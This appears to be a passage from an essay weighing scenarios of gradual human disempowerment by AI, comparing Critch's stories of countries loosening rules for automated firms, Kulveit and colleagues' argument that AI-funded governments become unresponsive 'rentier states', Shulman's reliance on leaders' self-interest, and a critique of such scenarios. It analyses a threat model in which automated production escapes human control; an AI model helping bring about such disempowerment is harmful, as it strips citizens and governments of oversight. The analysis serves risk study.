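Critch doubts that governments can agree to stop mainly because of Story 1c, in which countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. The countries face the same dilemma as the firms. A country with 1% of the world's population that takes in the factories gets all the jobs and taxes they bring, but suffers only about 1% of any harm that spreads evenly over the planet.

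The same reasoning gives large countries more reason to hold out. A country with a fifth of the world's people would suffer a fifth of the harm, and it could refuse to buy goods from a haven or threaten it with force. The governments in story 1c do neither. Critch also cites policy research which found that countries and companies sometimes race to the top or the middle. He supports one kind of regulatory competition himself, a proposal for private regulators to compete at finding good rules for AI, in the hope that they would keep up with the technology better than officials do. So story 1c could happen, particularly among small countries, but Critch gives no strong reason why the countries with the largest markets would join in.

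Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, run offices, serve as soldiers and mostly obey the law without being forced. If AI takes over this work, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to listen to voters. They compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to its people. They add that rival states will also be under pressure to automate, and that companies will spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politicians and the public.

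Suppose a hypothetical government raises 100 billion dollars a year, 30 billion of it from automated companies. A strict rule that drives away a third of those companies costs the government 10 billion a year. If the companies' share later grows to 80 billion, the same rule costs about 27 billion. The rule protects as many people as before, but the finance minister has much more reason to oppose it.

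This weakens only part of Shulman's argument. He relied on leaders wanting to stay alive, which they would still want even if they no longer needed taxpayers. Such a president might act to keep the atmosphere breathable but do little about a ruined water supply that harmed only other people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore make a strong case that governments might neglect their citizens, but a weaker case that they would let everybody die.

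Automation could also make a government stronger. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to improve surveillance and policing, and they worry that protest will stop working. A state with these powers might also be able to shut down a company that today's governments couldn't, provided it controlled its own AI systems. If it rented them from the Production Web, it would need the help of the companies it was trying to shut down.

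*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. A recession, a war or a frightened public could interrupt that advance. Kulveit and colleagues answer part of this objection by arguing that people might notice the danger and still not stop it, because each institution that could resist, such as the state, is under pressure from the others.

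If they are right, governments will find it easiest to act while they still depend on people for taxes and soldiers. In the 2021 stories, that is also when goods are cheapest and the harm is hardest to see. Shulman's honest advisers would matter most then, because they could warn leaders years before anyone ran short of water. Leaders would still have to accept a definite loss of growth to prevent a disaster they knew about only from a forecast.
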